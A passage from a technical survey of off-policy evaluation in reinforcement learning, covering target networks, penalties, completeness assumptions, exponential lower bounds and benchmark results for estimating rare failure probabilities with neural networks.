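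Theorems for nonlinear approximators need stronger assumptions. Fellows and colleagues assume that the updates would contract if each fit to the frozen target network were run to completion. They prove that, with a constant step size and enough updates between target network refreshes (a large enough K), the error shrinks until only sampling noise remains. If the step size decays to zero, as classical proofs require, the target network does not affect whether the method converges.

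The newest result, from *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (van der Werf, Rozada and Marques, 2026), is a convergence condition on two constants, q and L. With the target frozen, one step shrinks the difference between any two settings of w to at most a fraction q of its size. Changing θ by one unit moves the result of the step by at most L. The method converges to a neighbourhood of its limit if L is less than 1 − q, with some allowance for sampling noise. In the two-state example, 1 − q is 2.5α and L is 2.98α, so the condition fails at every step size. An analyst can calculate both constants for a linear model, but for a neural network the condition is an assumption, and van der Werf and colleagues do not claim that it holds in general. Their theorem also requires independent samples rather than consecutive steps of a trajectory.

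### Penalties and layer normalisation

Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, show that a target network acts as an implicit penalty on change, and propose an explicit penalty that is easier to tune. Fellows and colleagues use a regulariser that vanishes when w equals θ, so it does not move the limit. They prove that complete fits contract under some setting of this regulariser. This does not restore convergence in the two-state example. A pull of strength η toward the frozen copy changes the growth factor to 1 + 0.48/(2.5 + η), which is still above 1, and the settings of the full regulariser that bring the factor below 1 leave the inner regression without a minimum.

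A *ridge* penalty, which discourages large parameters, restores convergence but changes the value the algorithm converges to. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* proves convergence for linear approximators that combine such a penalty with a target network and bounds on the parameters. In the two-state example, adding λw′² to the squared error gives a growth factor of 5.96/(5 + λ), which is below 1 once λ exceeds 0.96. The table shows the limits when each step in B has a crash probability of 10⁻⁵, which makes the true failure probability 10⁻³ from both states.

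| Penalty λ | Growth factor | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.192 | diverges | diverges |
| 0.97 | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 0.993 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 0.851 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 0.397 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The reported risk falls as the method converges faster, so an evaluator who raises λ until training looks stable is in effect choosing the reported failure probability. Che and colleagues note that the solution a regularised method converges to can be less accurate than leaving every parameter at zero.

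*Layer normalisation* rescales the outputs of a hidden layer for each input, so that they don't grow with the input or with the weights of earlier layers. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses it to limit how strong the penalty on the final-layer weights has to be. If a change in those weights moves the estimate for the present state by b and the estimate for the next state by a, it contributes γab − b² to instability, which is at most γ²a²/4. Normalisation keeps a no larger than the weight change, provided the activation function has a slope of at most 1. A penalty slightly stronger than γ²/4 therefore outweighs the instability for any mixture of data.

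Gallici and colleagues prove that a normalised network with penalties of this kind on its weights converges off-policy if its width exceeds some finite threshold. The theorem does not give this threshold, and it assumes bounded parameters and suitably shrinking step sizes.

The penalty that guarantees convergence can make value estimates much less accurate. If both features in the two-state example are halved, so that neither exceeds 1, and there is no discounting, that penalty corresponds to λ just above 2 and makes the estimate for A about fifty times too low. Gallici and colleagues warn that a strong penalty pulls the limit toward zero and advise using it sparingly. In their test on Baird's example, normalisation provided most of the stability and a small penalty was enough. But every true value in that example is zero, so a pull toward zero would not have shown up as an error. In their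 other experiments, including 57 Atari games, normalisation kept training stable without any penalty, but those experiments measured the agents' performance and not the accuracy of their value estimates.

### Very wide networks

When a very wide network is trained, each weight moves very little, and the output stays close to its linear expansion around the initial parameters θ₀:

v(s; θ) ≈ v(s; θ₀) + ∇v(s; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

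A linear model whose features are the network's initial gradients can approximate a wide enough network. Cai, Yang and colleagues use this approximation in *Neural Temporal-Difference Learning Converges to Global Optima* to prove that temporal-difference learning with such a network reaches the global minimum of the projected Bellman error. The extended version, *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (2019), covers networks with several layers. *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) works out how much data and width such a guarantee needs.

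These policy-evaluation proofs rely on data from the policy's own distribution. Gallici and colleagues point out that linear models can diverge on data from other distributions, so making the network wider does not by itself solve the off-policy problem. Networks used in practice also learn their features during training, whereas the linear approximation holds them almost fixed.

Che and colleagues combine a target network with a linear model that has more parameters than there are distinct state-action pairs in the data. Such a model can match every target exactly, so the projection no longer distorts the estimates at the recorded points. Divergence can come only from next states missing from the data, where the model has to extrapolate. If the extrapolated values are never larger than the largest recorded one, the method converges for any data proportions, provided K is large enough. Complete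 episodes satisfy this condition because every next state is either in the data or the end of a run. In the two-state example, the extra parameters make the estimates converge as they do with a table.

K, the number of steps per target, may have to be very large. For 10,000 distinct pairs and γ = 0.99, the formula of Che and colleagues gives a K of about 9,900 if each step closes 0.1% of the remaining gap in the slowest direction. The theory is less settled without a target network. Wu and colleagues found that one published convergence condition for over-parameterised temporal-difference learning was neither necessary nor sufficient, and that another could never hold.

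Training can also converge to the value of the wrong policy. To evaluate a target policy from complete logged episodes, Che and colleagues weight each recorded next step by its importance ratio, divided by the sum of the ratios for all recordings of the same state and action. In a continuous problem, nearly every state occurs only once, so the ratio is divided by itself and every weight is 1. The fitted values then reproduce the outcomes of the logging policy's runs. Training converges with zero error, but the target policy has not influenced those values. The weighting becomes correct only as the number of visits to each state-action pair grows.

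None of these theorems covers an ordinary network trained on another policy's data under conditions an evaluator could check beforehand. The result of Gallici and colleagues comes closest, since many networks now use layer normalisation, but an evaluator cannot tell whether a given network is wide enough. Van der Laan and Kallus state that standard networks of finite width fall outside their proof, which requires the average of any two functions in the class to be in the class too.

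### How far the limit can be from the truth

For a linear approximator and on-policy data, a short geometric argument tightens Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's multiple of 1/(1 − γ). Let b be the smallest error that any parameters could achieve and e the error of the limit, both weighted by how often the system visits each state. The projection splits the error of the limit into two perpendicular parts. One is b, and the other is the distance from the best fit to the limit, which is at most γe because the limit comes from one Bellman step and one projection. By Pythagoras,

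e² ≤ b² + γ²e², so e ≤ b/√(1 − γ²).

With γ = 0.99, this multiple is about 7, compared with 100 in the classical bound. Both multiples grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because an error in one estimate then carries over almost in full to the estimates for many earlier states. In undiscounted problems, the multiple is large when runs last many steps. Observing n steps before bootstrapping replaces γ with γⁿ, so using ten steps reduces the multiple from 7 to about 2.3 but makes the targets noisier.

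With off-policy data, Kolter's example shows that the error of ordinary temporal-difference learning can exceed any fixed multiple of the smallest achievable error. Che and colleagues obtain a bound for their over-parameterised method if the data cover every state and action and the transition probabilities are exact. The largest error of the limit is then at most 2/(1 − γ) times the smallest achievable one, or 200 times with γ = 0.99. For the left turn with a crash probability of 1.70 × 10⁻⁶, this bound would guarantee 10% accuracy only if the approximator could match the true values to within 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in every state. Those states include the moments just before a collision, when the true probability is close to 1.

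## How much data does off-policy evaluation need with a function class?

Convergence proofs describe the estimate a method would reach with unlimited data. A hospital or an operator of automated cars has a fixed number of records, and an evaluator wants to know how accurate an estimate those records can support. That depends on what the evaluator can assume about the function class and the data. Even under some assumptions that seem favorable, the number of records needed grows exponentially with the horizon.

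### Weighting whole trajectories

Importance sampling needs no function class. The evaluator multiplies the total reward of each recorded trajectory by its importance weight, the product of H ratios of action probabilities, and averages the results.

In Jiang and Xie's problem with one state and two actions, a trajectory's weight is 2^H if the random logging policy picked the target policy's action at all H steps, which has probability 2^−H, and 0 otherwise. With 20 steps, about one trajectory in a million has a weight of 1,048,576, and the rest have a weight of 0. Ten thousand trajectories have about a 1% chance of including one with a nonzero weight, so the evaluator will almost always report a failure probability of zero.

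Suppose the target policy fails on the last step with a small probability μ. The weighted outcome has a variance of about 2^H μ, compared with about μ for runs of the target policy, so the evaluator needs 2^H times as many trajectories as plain Monte Carlo. To estimate a failure probability of 1.70 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10%, it needs about 6 × 10¹³ trajectories of 20 steps.

Off-policy evaluation needs much less data if the two policies nearly agree. If no ratio exceeds 1 + 1/H, their product over H steps stays below 2.72, however long the horizon. Over 20 steps, the target policy can then raise the probability of any action by at most 5% of its old value. A minor software update might meet that condition, but a redesigned controller would not.

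*Doubly robust* estimators add a fitted value function f to reduce the variance. They work backwards through each trajectory with the rule

D_t = f(s_t, π) + ρ_t · [ r_t + D_{t+1} − f(s_t, a_t) ],

where ρ_t is the ratio for step t, f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions of the target policy π in s, and D is 0 after the last step. If the ratios are right, the term in brackets corrects any error in f on average. If f is right, that term averages to zero whatever the ratios are. A network used in this way affects the noise but introduces no bias, provided the evaluator trained it on other data and knows the ratios.

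However, Jiang and Xie note that these estimators need about as much data as plain weighting. In the one-state problem, even a perfect f would not help, because a crash on the last step is still random and its outcome has a weight of 2^H.

### What a value function can gain

Plain weighting treats the 2^H possible action sequences as separate cases, although they all pass through the same state. A value function can use every recorded step that shows the target policy's action. About half of the steps do, which gives about 10,000 observations from a thousand trajectories of 20 steps.

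Let f(s, a) be an estimate of the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then following the target policy. One exact Bellman step turns f into

(Tf)(s, a) = E[ r + γ f(s′, π) ].

*Bellman completeness* is a stronger assumption than realizability because it also requires the function class to contain Tf for every f in the class. The system with states A and B that never fails satisfies realizability but not completeness. A Bellman step turns the estimates w and 2w into 2w and 1.98w, which the approximator cannot represent unless w is zero.

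With completeness and good coverage, the required data grow only polynomially. Jiang and Xie's proof starts from the *Bellman residual*, f − Tf, which measures how far an estimate is from satisfying the Bellman equation. Along one run of the target policy, the starting estimate equals the sum of the drops from each estimate to the next, because everything in between cancels and the estimate after the end is zero. Subtracting the rewards and averaging over runs gives

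J_f − J = Σ γ^t E_π[ (f − Tf)(s_t, a_t) ] = 1/(1 − γ) · E_{d^π}[ f − Tf ].

J_f is the estimated value of the target policy, and J is its true value. The *occupancy* d^π is the distribution of states and actions the target policy visits, with later steps discounted. Without discounting, the error is the sum of the expected residuals over the run.

This identity explains how fitted Q-evaluation could estimate a crash probability of 10⁻⁵ when the true value was 10⁻³, in the variant where each step in B has a crash probability of 10⁻⁵. The final residual was about 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ in A and about −10⁻⁵ in B. A run visits A once and B a hundred times on average, so the residuals add up to −99 × 10⁻⁵, which equals the error in the estimate.

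The evaluator now needs to bound the residual but cannot observe it, because Tf is an average over possible next states and each record shows only one of them. The squared gap between f(s, a) and the recorded target r + γf(s′, π) therefore combines the squared residual with the variance of the target. That variance depends on f, so minimising the gap favours functions that vary little from one next state to another. This bias is a problem near a hazard, where the values should vary a great deal.

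The remedy that Jiang and Xie describe is to estimate the spread and subtract it. The estimate is the smallest squared error with which any function in the class predicts the target. It is accurate only if the class contains the best possible predictor, Tf, for every candidate f, which is why the proof requires completeness. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the fitted function then satisfies

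√E_D[ (f − Tf)² ] ≤ V_max · √( log(|F|/δ) / n ),

where D is the distribution of the recorded data, n the number of recorded steps, which the theorem treats as independent, and |F| the number of functions in the class.

This inequality limits the residual in the recorded states, whereas the error depends on the residual in the states that the target policy visits. Let C_π be the largest ratio between the frequency of a state-action pair under d^π and its frequency in the records. Changing from one distribution to the other multiplies a mean square by at most C_π. Since an average never exceeds the root mean square, the final bound, again up to a constant, is

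|J_f − J| ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C_π · log(|F|/δ) / n ).

In the one-state problem, C_π is 2 at every horizon, whereas the factor for trajectory weighting was 2^H. Fitted Q-evaluation has a similar guarantee if the records cover the target policy's states at each time step separately.

A polynomial bound can still require too much data to be practical. For example, estimating a failure probability to within 0.01 requires about 2 × 10¹⁴ recorded steps if V_max = 1, C_π = 2, 1/(1 − γ) = 20, δ = 0.05 and the hidden constant is 1. This assumes a network with a million 32-bit parameters, so log |F| is about 2.2 × 10⁷. Sharper measures of a network's complexity exist, but Jiang and Xie report that they are hard to apply here because the regression targets depend on earlier fits to the same data.

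### Larger networks and completeness

In ordinary regression, enlarging the function class can't make its best approximation worse. But enlarging a complete class can make it incomplete, because the class must also contain the Bellman update of every added function. The earlier system of A and B that never fails is an example. The class that contains only the zero function is complete. Adding all functions of the form (w, 2w) makes it incomplete, and adding every remaining pair of values turns it into a table, which is complete again. An evaluator therefore can't justify assuming completeness by saying that the network is large.

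Completeness holds in some structured problems. Suppose the transition probabilities factor as P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s′), where φ is a known feature vector, and the rewards are linear in φ. One Bellman step then turns any function into a linear function of φ, so the class of linear functions of φ is complete. Jiang and Xie also describe how to construct an approximately complete class from a list of candidate models, which must include the true system but can have dynamics of any form. The evaluator repeatedly adds the Bellman update of every function in the class under every model, for about as many rounds as the horizon has steps.

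### Realizable, well covered and still exponential

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that, without completeness, perfect features and evenly spread data are not enough for sample-efficient off-policy evaluation. They assume that the value function of every policy, not just the target policy, is exactly linear in d known features, and that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, ordinary least squares needs only a modest number of samples when the horizon is one step. With a horizon of H steps, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the target policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

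The proof uses a small system with H levels, each containing d/2 ordinary states and one special state. In every state, one action leads to the special state of the next level, and the other leads to the current state's counterpart at the next level. The data include both actions in every ordinary state but no visits to any special state.

Each ordinary state has a separate feature for each action. The feature vector of the special state is the sum of the ordinary states' vectors for the first action, divided by √(d/2) to give it length 1. Because values are linear in the features, the special state's value must be √(d/2) times the average value of the first action in the ordinary states. That action leads to the next special state, so the factor applies again at every level.

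Ordinary states give no reward until the last level, where they pay +1 or −1 with a tiny average of r₀. The special states' rewards make the values consistent with the features. With d = 8, the factor is 2, and over 20 levels the values are:

| Level | Ordinary state, first action | Special state |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (last) | r₀ | 2r₀ |
| 19 | 2r₀ | 4r₀ |
| 18 | 4r₀ | 8r₀ |
| 1 | 524,288r₀ | 1,048,576r₀ |

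A run starts in the special state of level 1. The policy's value is 0 if r₀ is 0 and 1 if r₀ is 2⁻²⁰. The records differ between these two cases only in the rewards at the last level, which amount to flips of a coin that is either fair or biased by about one part in a million. Telling the coins apart takes on the order of 4²⁰, or about 10¹², flips.

Every estimator needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon on this problem. Least-squares evaluation, for example, is unbiased, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon. Wang and colleagues also give a version with random transitions and rewards at only two states of the last level, which is closer to a problem with rare failures.

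Amortila, Jiang and Xie showed in 2020 that, in the discounted setting, evaluation can be impossible with any amount of data even when there are only two states and one feature. The same can happen without discounting if runs end at random. Suppose half of all runs from state X end safely and half move to state Y, where a run crashes with unknown probability p and otherwise ends safely. The true crash probabilities from X and Y are p/2 and p, and an approximator with the estimates w/2 and w matches them when w = p. Suppose also that the records contain only steps that start in X. These records cover the single feature, but the Bellman equation for X is w/2 = ½ · w, which is true for every w, so even unlimited data of this kind are consistent with every value of p from 0 to 1.

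In both examples, the records omit states that the target policy visits, but better coverage of states would not be enough in general. Foster and colleagues proved in 2021 that realizability is insufficient even when C_π is bounded. Recording complete runs would reveal p in the example with X and Y, but Jia and colleagues showed in 2024 that the general problem remains exponentially hard with trajectory data.

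Wang and colleagues identify two conditions that bring the data needed for least-squares evaluation back to a practical amount. The first is completeness. The second is that the target policy's next steps stay close enough to the recorded data that the product of the mismatch factors C_h over all levels remains small. Over 20 levels, a factor of 1.1 per level gives a product of 6.7, while a factor of 2 gives about a million.

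### What can replace completeness

The negative results show that an evaluator needs something beyond realizability and coverage, but it does not have to be completeness. One alternative is to model the *occupancy ratio* w(s, a) = d^π(s, a)/d^D(s, a), the quantity whose maximum is C_π. Weighting each recorded reward by this ratio gives the target policy's value:

J = 1/(1 − γ) · E_D[ w(s, a) · r ].

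In the one-state problem, the ratio is 2 for the target policy's action and 0 for the other, regardless of the horizon. But the evaluator has to learn this ratio, because it depends on the unknown dynamics.

Marginalised importance sampling methods use a class of candidate ratios alongside the class of value functions. One version chooses the value function that minimises the largest weighted average residual over all candidate ratios. It does not square the residuals, so the random spread of the targets averages out and completeness is unnecessary. Instead, the ratio class must contain the true ratio, or at least one that weights the residuals equivalently. Training requires minimising over one class while maximising over the other, a difficulty that Jiang and Xie say has contributed to the methods' lack of popularity with neural networks.

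The method of van der Laan and Kallus keeps fitted Q-evaluation and uses an estimated occupancy ratio only to weight the regressions. With exact weights, the method doesn't need completeness, and each round is a contraction, by a factor of √γ under the default choice. For γ = 0.99, the error of the limit is then at most about 200 times the smallest achievable error. Estimated weights add an error at most proportional to the error in the weights times the distance between the Bellman targets and the function class. A rough ratio therefore adds little error if the class is nearly complete.

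The weights must still be estimated, and earlier estimators of the ratio usually relied on an auxiliary class of test functions rich enough to detect errors in the estimate. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) presents a method that needs neither this class nor the completeness assumption for ratios. The method repeatedly moves the current estimate of the occupancy one step forward under the target policy, mixes in the starting distribution and fits the result. It measures the fit by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. An exact step shrinks the divergence from the true occupancy by a factor of γ, and fitting by the same measure preserves this contraction. The method still assumes coverage, a function class that contains the true ratio, and a ratio above zero throughout the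 data.

If coverage fails, a variant of the method counts only the rewards a run collects before it first reaches an uncovered state-action pair. When rewards are non-negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value, apart from estimation error. If the reward is 1 for failure, the result is a lower bound on the failure probability, which can't show that a system is safe. An evaluator could instead give a reward of 1 for finishing safely. Subtracting the resulting lower bound from 1 gives an upper bound on the probability of not finishing safely, but this counts every run that leaves the covered region as a failure.

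An estimated ratio ŵ and a fitted value function f can also form a doubly robust estimator without the product of H ratios:

Ĵ = f(s₀, π) + 1/(1 − γ) · average of ŵ(s, a) · [ r + γ f(s′, π) − f(s, a) ].

Exact weights would remove the whole error of f, by the identity for the sum of residuals. With estimated weights, the remaining bias depends on the error in ŵ multiplied by the residual of f, so two moderately accurate models can give an accurate estimate. Consider the example where fitted Q-evaluation gave 10⁻⁵ and the true value is 10⁻³. If the estimated weight for B is 10% too low, the corrected estimate is about 9 × 10⁻⁴.

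*Q-MMR* (Li and Jiang, 2026) requires only realizability and no model of the ratio. The method gives each recorded step its own weight, working forward from the start of the trajectories. At each level, it chooses weights that make two averages equal for every function in the class. The first is the weighted average over the recorded actions, and the second is the average that the target policy's actions would give under the previous level's weights. Because the class contains the true value function, the two averages also match for that function, and the rest of the proof is another telescoping sum. The error is at most the sum of the mismatches plus sampling noise proportional to the root mean square of the weights.

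This bound also has no term for the size of the function class, which made the million-parameter example need so much data. It is consistent with the exponential lower bound because the weights can become enormous. In Wang and colleagues' system with d = 8, exact matching doubles the weights at every level, and by level 20 half the records have a weight of about two million.

For linear models, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, also replace completeness with a new measure of coverage. They study LSTDQ, a method that solves for the fixed point of fitted Q-evaluation directly instead of iterating. Let φ be the feature vector of a recorded step, φ′ that of the next state with the target policy's action, and φ₀ the average feature vector at the start. The method computes

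M = E_D[ φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ ], b = E_D[ φ r ],

and solves Mθ = b. With equal data on A and B in the system that never fails, the equation is −0.48w = 0. It gives the correct answer, w = 0, although repeated regression diverges.

Their coverage parameter is

C_φ = (1 − γ)² · φ₀ᵀ M⁻¹ Σ M⁻ᵀ φ₀, with Σ = E_D[ φφᵀ ],

and, for large n, the error is at most of order V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C_φ log(1/δ)/n). The parameter describes how well the data cover the path that the features would follow if the best linear prediction of the next features were exact. Under completeness that prediction is exact, and C_φ reduces to the standard linear measure of coverage. The new theorem thus covers the older cases and others where completeness fails, provided that M is invertible and the true value function is linear in the features.

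### Which assumptions an evaluator can test

If the system logged its action probabilities, the evaluator can calculate every trajectory weight exactly. C_π is harder to check because it depends on the states the target policy would visit, and Jiang and Xie describe it as generally inaccessible. The newer coverage measures are more practical. Li and Jiang's method produces its weights from the records, and Amortila and colleagues prove a version of their bound whose coverage parameter also comes entirely from the data.

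Such a parameter can reveal errors even when the estimate converges. In Kolter's example, raising the first state's share of the data from 50% to 71% made the converged estimate badly wrong. The same change raises C_φ from about 0.8 to about 19,000 for runs that start in that state. In the example with X and Y, M is zero and the parameter is infinite. But the bounds that use these measures assume realizability, so a small value does not rule out an error caused by the wrong function class.

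An evaluator can test for a failure of completeness by taking a fitted f, calculating its Bellman targets and training a more flexible model to predict them. If that model predicts held-out targets clearly better than the original class can, the class does not contain Tf. Confirming completeness is harder, because a class that passes this test for a few functions may still fail it for others.

Realizability is even harder to test. Jiang and Xie consider an evaluator with two candidate functions, one of which is exactly right. Even when the data have good coverage, the usual regression methods can't identify the right one without a further class of helper functions. BVFT, a method Xie and Jiang published in 2021, rounds both candidates' values to a grid of width ε and groups the state-action pairs on which both rounded values agree. Averaging within groups is stable, and there are at most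 about (V_max/ε)² groups, however many states the system has. But for failure probabilities near 10⁻⁶, the grid has to be at least that fine, which allows up to 10¹² groups. The method also needs good coverage in the grouped system and still assumes that one candidate is right.

A simulator allows a more direct test of the Bellman residual. The evaluator draws two independent next states from the same state and action, calculates the gap between estimate and target for each, and multiplies the two gaps. The average product is an unbiased estimate of the squared residual for any function, even without completeness. However, the test needs many samples when failures are rare. In the example where the reported crash probability was a hundredth of the true figure, the residual in B was 10⁻⁵, so the evaluator would need about 300,000 simulated steps from B for a 95% chance of seeing even one crash.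 The same amount of simulation would cover 3,000 complete runs, which would reveal the error without any value function.

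## How accurate is off-policy evaluation with neural networks in experiments?

The lower bounds hold for the hardest problem that satisfies a set of assumptions, and practical problems may be much easier. Researchers can measure how much easier only when they know the target policy's true value. In practice, they do this in simulation, where they can run the policy many times and compare its average return with the estimate.

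### More data, larger errors

In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested off-policy evaluation under conditions that met nearly all of the theory's assumptions except completeness. They used six standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill, and walking or running with four simulated robots. On each task they trained an agent in the usual way and used its final policy as the target. They froze the last hidden layer of the agent's value network and used its outputs as features. A network's output is a linear function of its last hidden layer, so a linear model on these features should come close to the target policy's true values.

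The records always included one million steps of the target policy. The researchers added as many as two million steps of random behaviour, which made the estimates worse, although in ordinary regression with adequate features such an addition should do little harm. The table shows the root-mean-square error of LSTD (LSTDQ with a small penalty λ) over 100 states and five repetitions.

| Task | Average true value | Target policy's data only | + 0.5 million random steps | + 1 million | + 2 million |
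|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 412 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 57.9 | 72.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,054 | 24.9 | 27.5 | 30.1 | 36.7 |
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

On Walker2d the error rose from 4% of the average true value to 20%, and on Hopper from 0.7% to 5%. The increase on HalfCheetah was smaller than the spread between repetitions. Fitted Q-evaluation also generally became less accurate as random data were added, both with these features and with randomly generated ones.

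In a second test, the added million steps came from one of four weaker policies. The researchers compared the error of fitted Q-evaluation with the gap in value between the target policy and the weaker one. If the error is larger than the gap, the estimate can't reliably distinguish the two policies. Each cell below gives the error, then the gap.

| Task | Weaker policy 1 | Weaker policy 2 | Weaker policy 3 | Weaker policy 4 |
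|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | >1,000 / 26 | >1,000 / 35 | >1,000 / 146 | >1,000 / 146 |
| CartPole | 6.6 / 4.2 | >1,000 / 7.0 | 9.2 / 8.1 | 15.1 / 12.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 35.5 / 118 | 36.5 / 166 | 36.8 / 346 | 86.3 / 483 |
| Hopper | 36.2 / −4.8 | 35.5 / −4.4 | 165 / 6.0 | >1,000 / 17.4 |
| MountainCar | 1.5 / 0.7 | 2.2 / 1.5 | 2.4 / 2.6 | >1,000 / 4.0 |
| Walker2d | 121 / 5.3 | >1,000 / 34.5 | 43.5 / 35.3 | >1,000 / 108 |

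The negative gaps arise because two of the weaker Hopper policies did slightly better than the target once rewards were discounted. The error exceeded the gap in 19 of 24 cases and was above 1,000 in nine. Four of the five cases where the error did not exceed the gap were on HalfCheetah, where the gaps are very large.

These results overstate the accuracy of both methods, because the researchers tried five values of λ and reported the one whose estimates were closest to the true value. Importance weighting would have done well here, because at least 30% of the trajectories came from the target policy and correct weights would therefore have had low variance. Wang and colleagues point out that realistic datasets would seldom contain so many trajectories from the target policy.

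### A matrix that multiplies the error

The same paper derives a formula for how the error develops. Let θ* be the true parameters and e_t the difference between the fitted parameters and θ* after round t. As before, φ is the feature vector of a recorded step and φ′ that of the next state with the target policy's action. Each round of fitted Q-evaluation then changes the error to

e_t = γL e_{t−1} + b,

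L = Λ⁻¹ E_D[ φφ′ᵀ ], with Λ = E_D[ φφᵀ ] + λI,

where b combines the sampling noise with the pull of the penalty. After T rounds,

e_T = (γL)^T e₀ + ( I + γL + … + (γL)^{T−1} ) b.

If γL stretches some direction in feature space, the error in that direction grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In the two-state system that never fails, γL is a single number, the growth factor of 1.192. LSTD solves for the fixed point directly, so its error can't grow from round to round. That error is (I − γL)⁻¹b, which is large whenever γL leaves some direction almost unchanged.

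Wang and colleagues checked the formula on an artificial problem with 100 random features. The true value function was exactly linear in those features, the outcomes had no randomness, and the data covered every feature direction well. The error still grew exponentially over 100 rounds, though more slowly with 200 records than with 100.

As in the theory for a fixed horizon, either completeness or a small enough mismatch limits the error. Here the mismatch is small enough if the data cover the starting states and one step under the target policy raises the mean square of the features by a factor of less than 1/γ² in every direction. With γ = 0.99, that allows an increase of about 2%. The experiment therefore suggests that the exponential lower bound describes a practical problem, at least for fixed features. It does not test evaluators that train the whole network on the records, as most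 now do.

### Which estimator wins

Two large comparisons of off-policy evaluation methods included neural networks. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) ran 33 estimators on eight environments, from small graphs that fit in a table to Enduro, an Atari racing game with runs of 1,000 steps. They obtained the true values from 10,000 runs of each target policy and counted how often each estimator came within 10% of the best one.

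No method was consistently the most accurate. MAGIC combined with fitted Q-evaluation was at or near the top most often, in 30.0% of cases. MAGIC uses importance weights for part of a trajectory and a fitted value function for the rest, and it did best when the function class was badly misspecified. Fitted Q-evaluation alone was at or near the top in 23.7% of cases and was strongest when data were scarce or the policies differed greatly. A method that estimates occupancy ratios reached 19.0%, mainly on long horizons, but was hard to set up for images. The best method that used only importance weights reached 4.7%.

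Run length affected accuracy less than is commonly assumed. In one comparison, longer runs made estimates 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the mismatch between the logging and target policies made them 100 times less accurate. On Enduro, no regression-based method convincingly beat the average return in the logged data, which doesn't depend on the target policy. Voloshin and colleagues also report that iterative methods such as fitted Q-evaluation typically do not converge in complex domains.

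*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of continuous control tasks, known as DOPE or DeepOPE, with 10 to 96 target policies per task. One group of tasks has favourable data. Agents in training produced the records, which include many successes and failures, and the target policies were learned from those same records. On these tasks, fitted Q-evaluation and learned models of the environment clearly outperformed the importance-weighting methods. In the other group, the records come from sources such as human demonstrations, random exploration or a narrow expert, and the target policies were trained separately. Fitted Q-evaluation still had the smallest absolute error, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimators ranked the policies better.

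The worst results came from a maze in which a four-legged robot gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. No estimator had a low absolute error, and only importance sampling consistently ranked policies better than chance. Estimating a failure probability involves the same reward structure, with a single reward at the end of some runs and zero everywhere else.

### Ranking policies and estimating their value

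Much of the encouraging evidence concerns ranking, which is all an engineer needs to choose the best of several controllers. But a correct ranking can come from badly wrong estimates. If three controllers fail with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, and an estimator gives a hundredth of each figure, the ranking is perfect but all three risk estimates are far too low. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that judging the danger of a deployment may still require an absolute measure.

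Even ranking works well only under good conditions. In the DOPE experiments, the rank correlation (1 for a perfect order, 0 for chance) was 0.69 on the favourable tasks and 0.25 on the others. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports correlations above 0.9 on most tasks for policies trained with two methods that keep them close to the recorded behaviour. For a third method, which does not, the correlation was quite low on the hardest locomotion tasks. In *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021), each of four standard estimators ranked policies worse than chance on at least one of 12 tasks.

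On tasks where one version of fitted Q-evaluation did badly, Fu and colleagues found that it severely overestimated the value of poor policies. For a safety assessment, overestimation is worse than underestimation because it makes the policies that most need to be stopped look better than they are.

### Tuning without a score

Fitted Q-evaluation has settings that must be chosen, such as the size of the network, the learning rate and the number of rounds. In supervised learning, an engineer would try several combinations and keep the one that best predicts held-out data. That check isn't available in off-policy evaluation, because the quantity to predict is the return of a policy that nobody has run. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation methods are used to tune the training of policies but have hyperparameters that also need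 tuning.

The obvious substitute is the squared gap between an estimate and its one-step target on held-out records. The target's variance biases this score even with unlimited data, as it does in fitting. Suppose half of all runs go from the start to a state where a crash is certain, and the other half go to a state where the run ends safely. The true crash probabilities are 0.5 at the start, 1 in the first of these states and 0 in the second. Another candidate estimates them as 0.1, 0.55 and 0.05. Averaged over all steps, the squared gap is 0.125 for the true values and 0.1025 for the other candidate, so the evaluator would choose the candidate that puts the crash probability at the start at a fifth of its true value.

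An evaluator can instead fit a second regression to predict each candidate's Bellman residual, but that regression needs tuning as well. The LSTD-Tournament of Liu and colleagues avoids this by using the candidates to test one another. It gives candidate Qᵢ the score

max over j of | average of Qⱼ(s, a) · [ Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, π) ] |

and selects the lowest. This score doesn't square the residuals, so it avoids that bias. In the crash example, the truth scores 0 and the rival 0.1625. The guarantee assumes that one candidate is exactly right, and it weakens when candidates are nearly proportional to one another, as two similar networks may well be.

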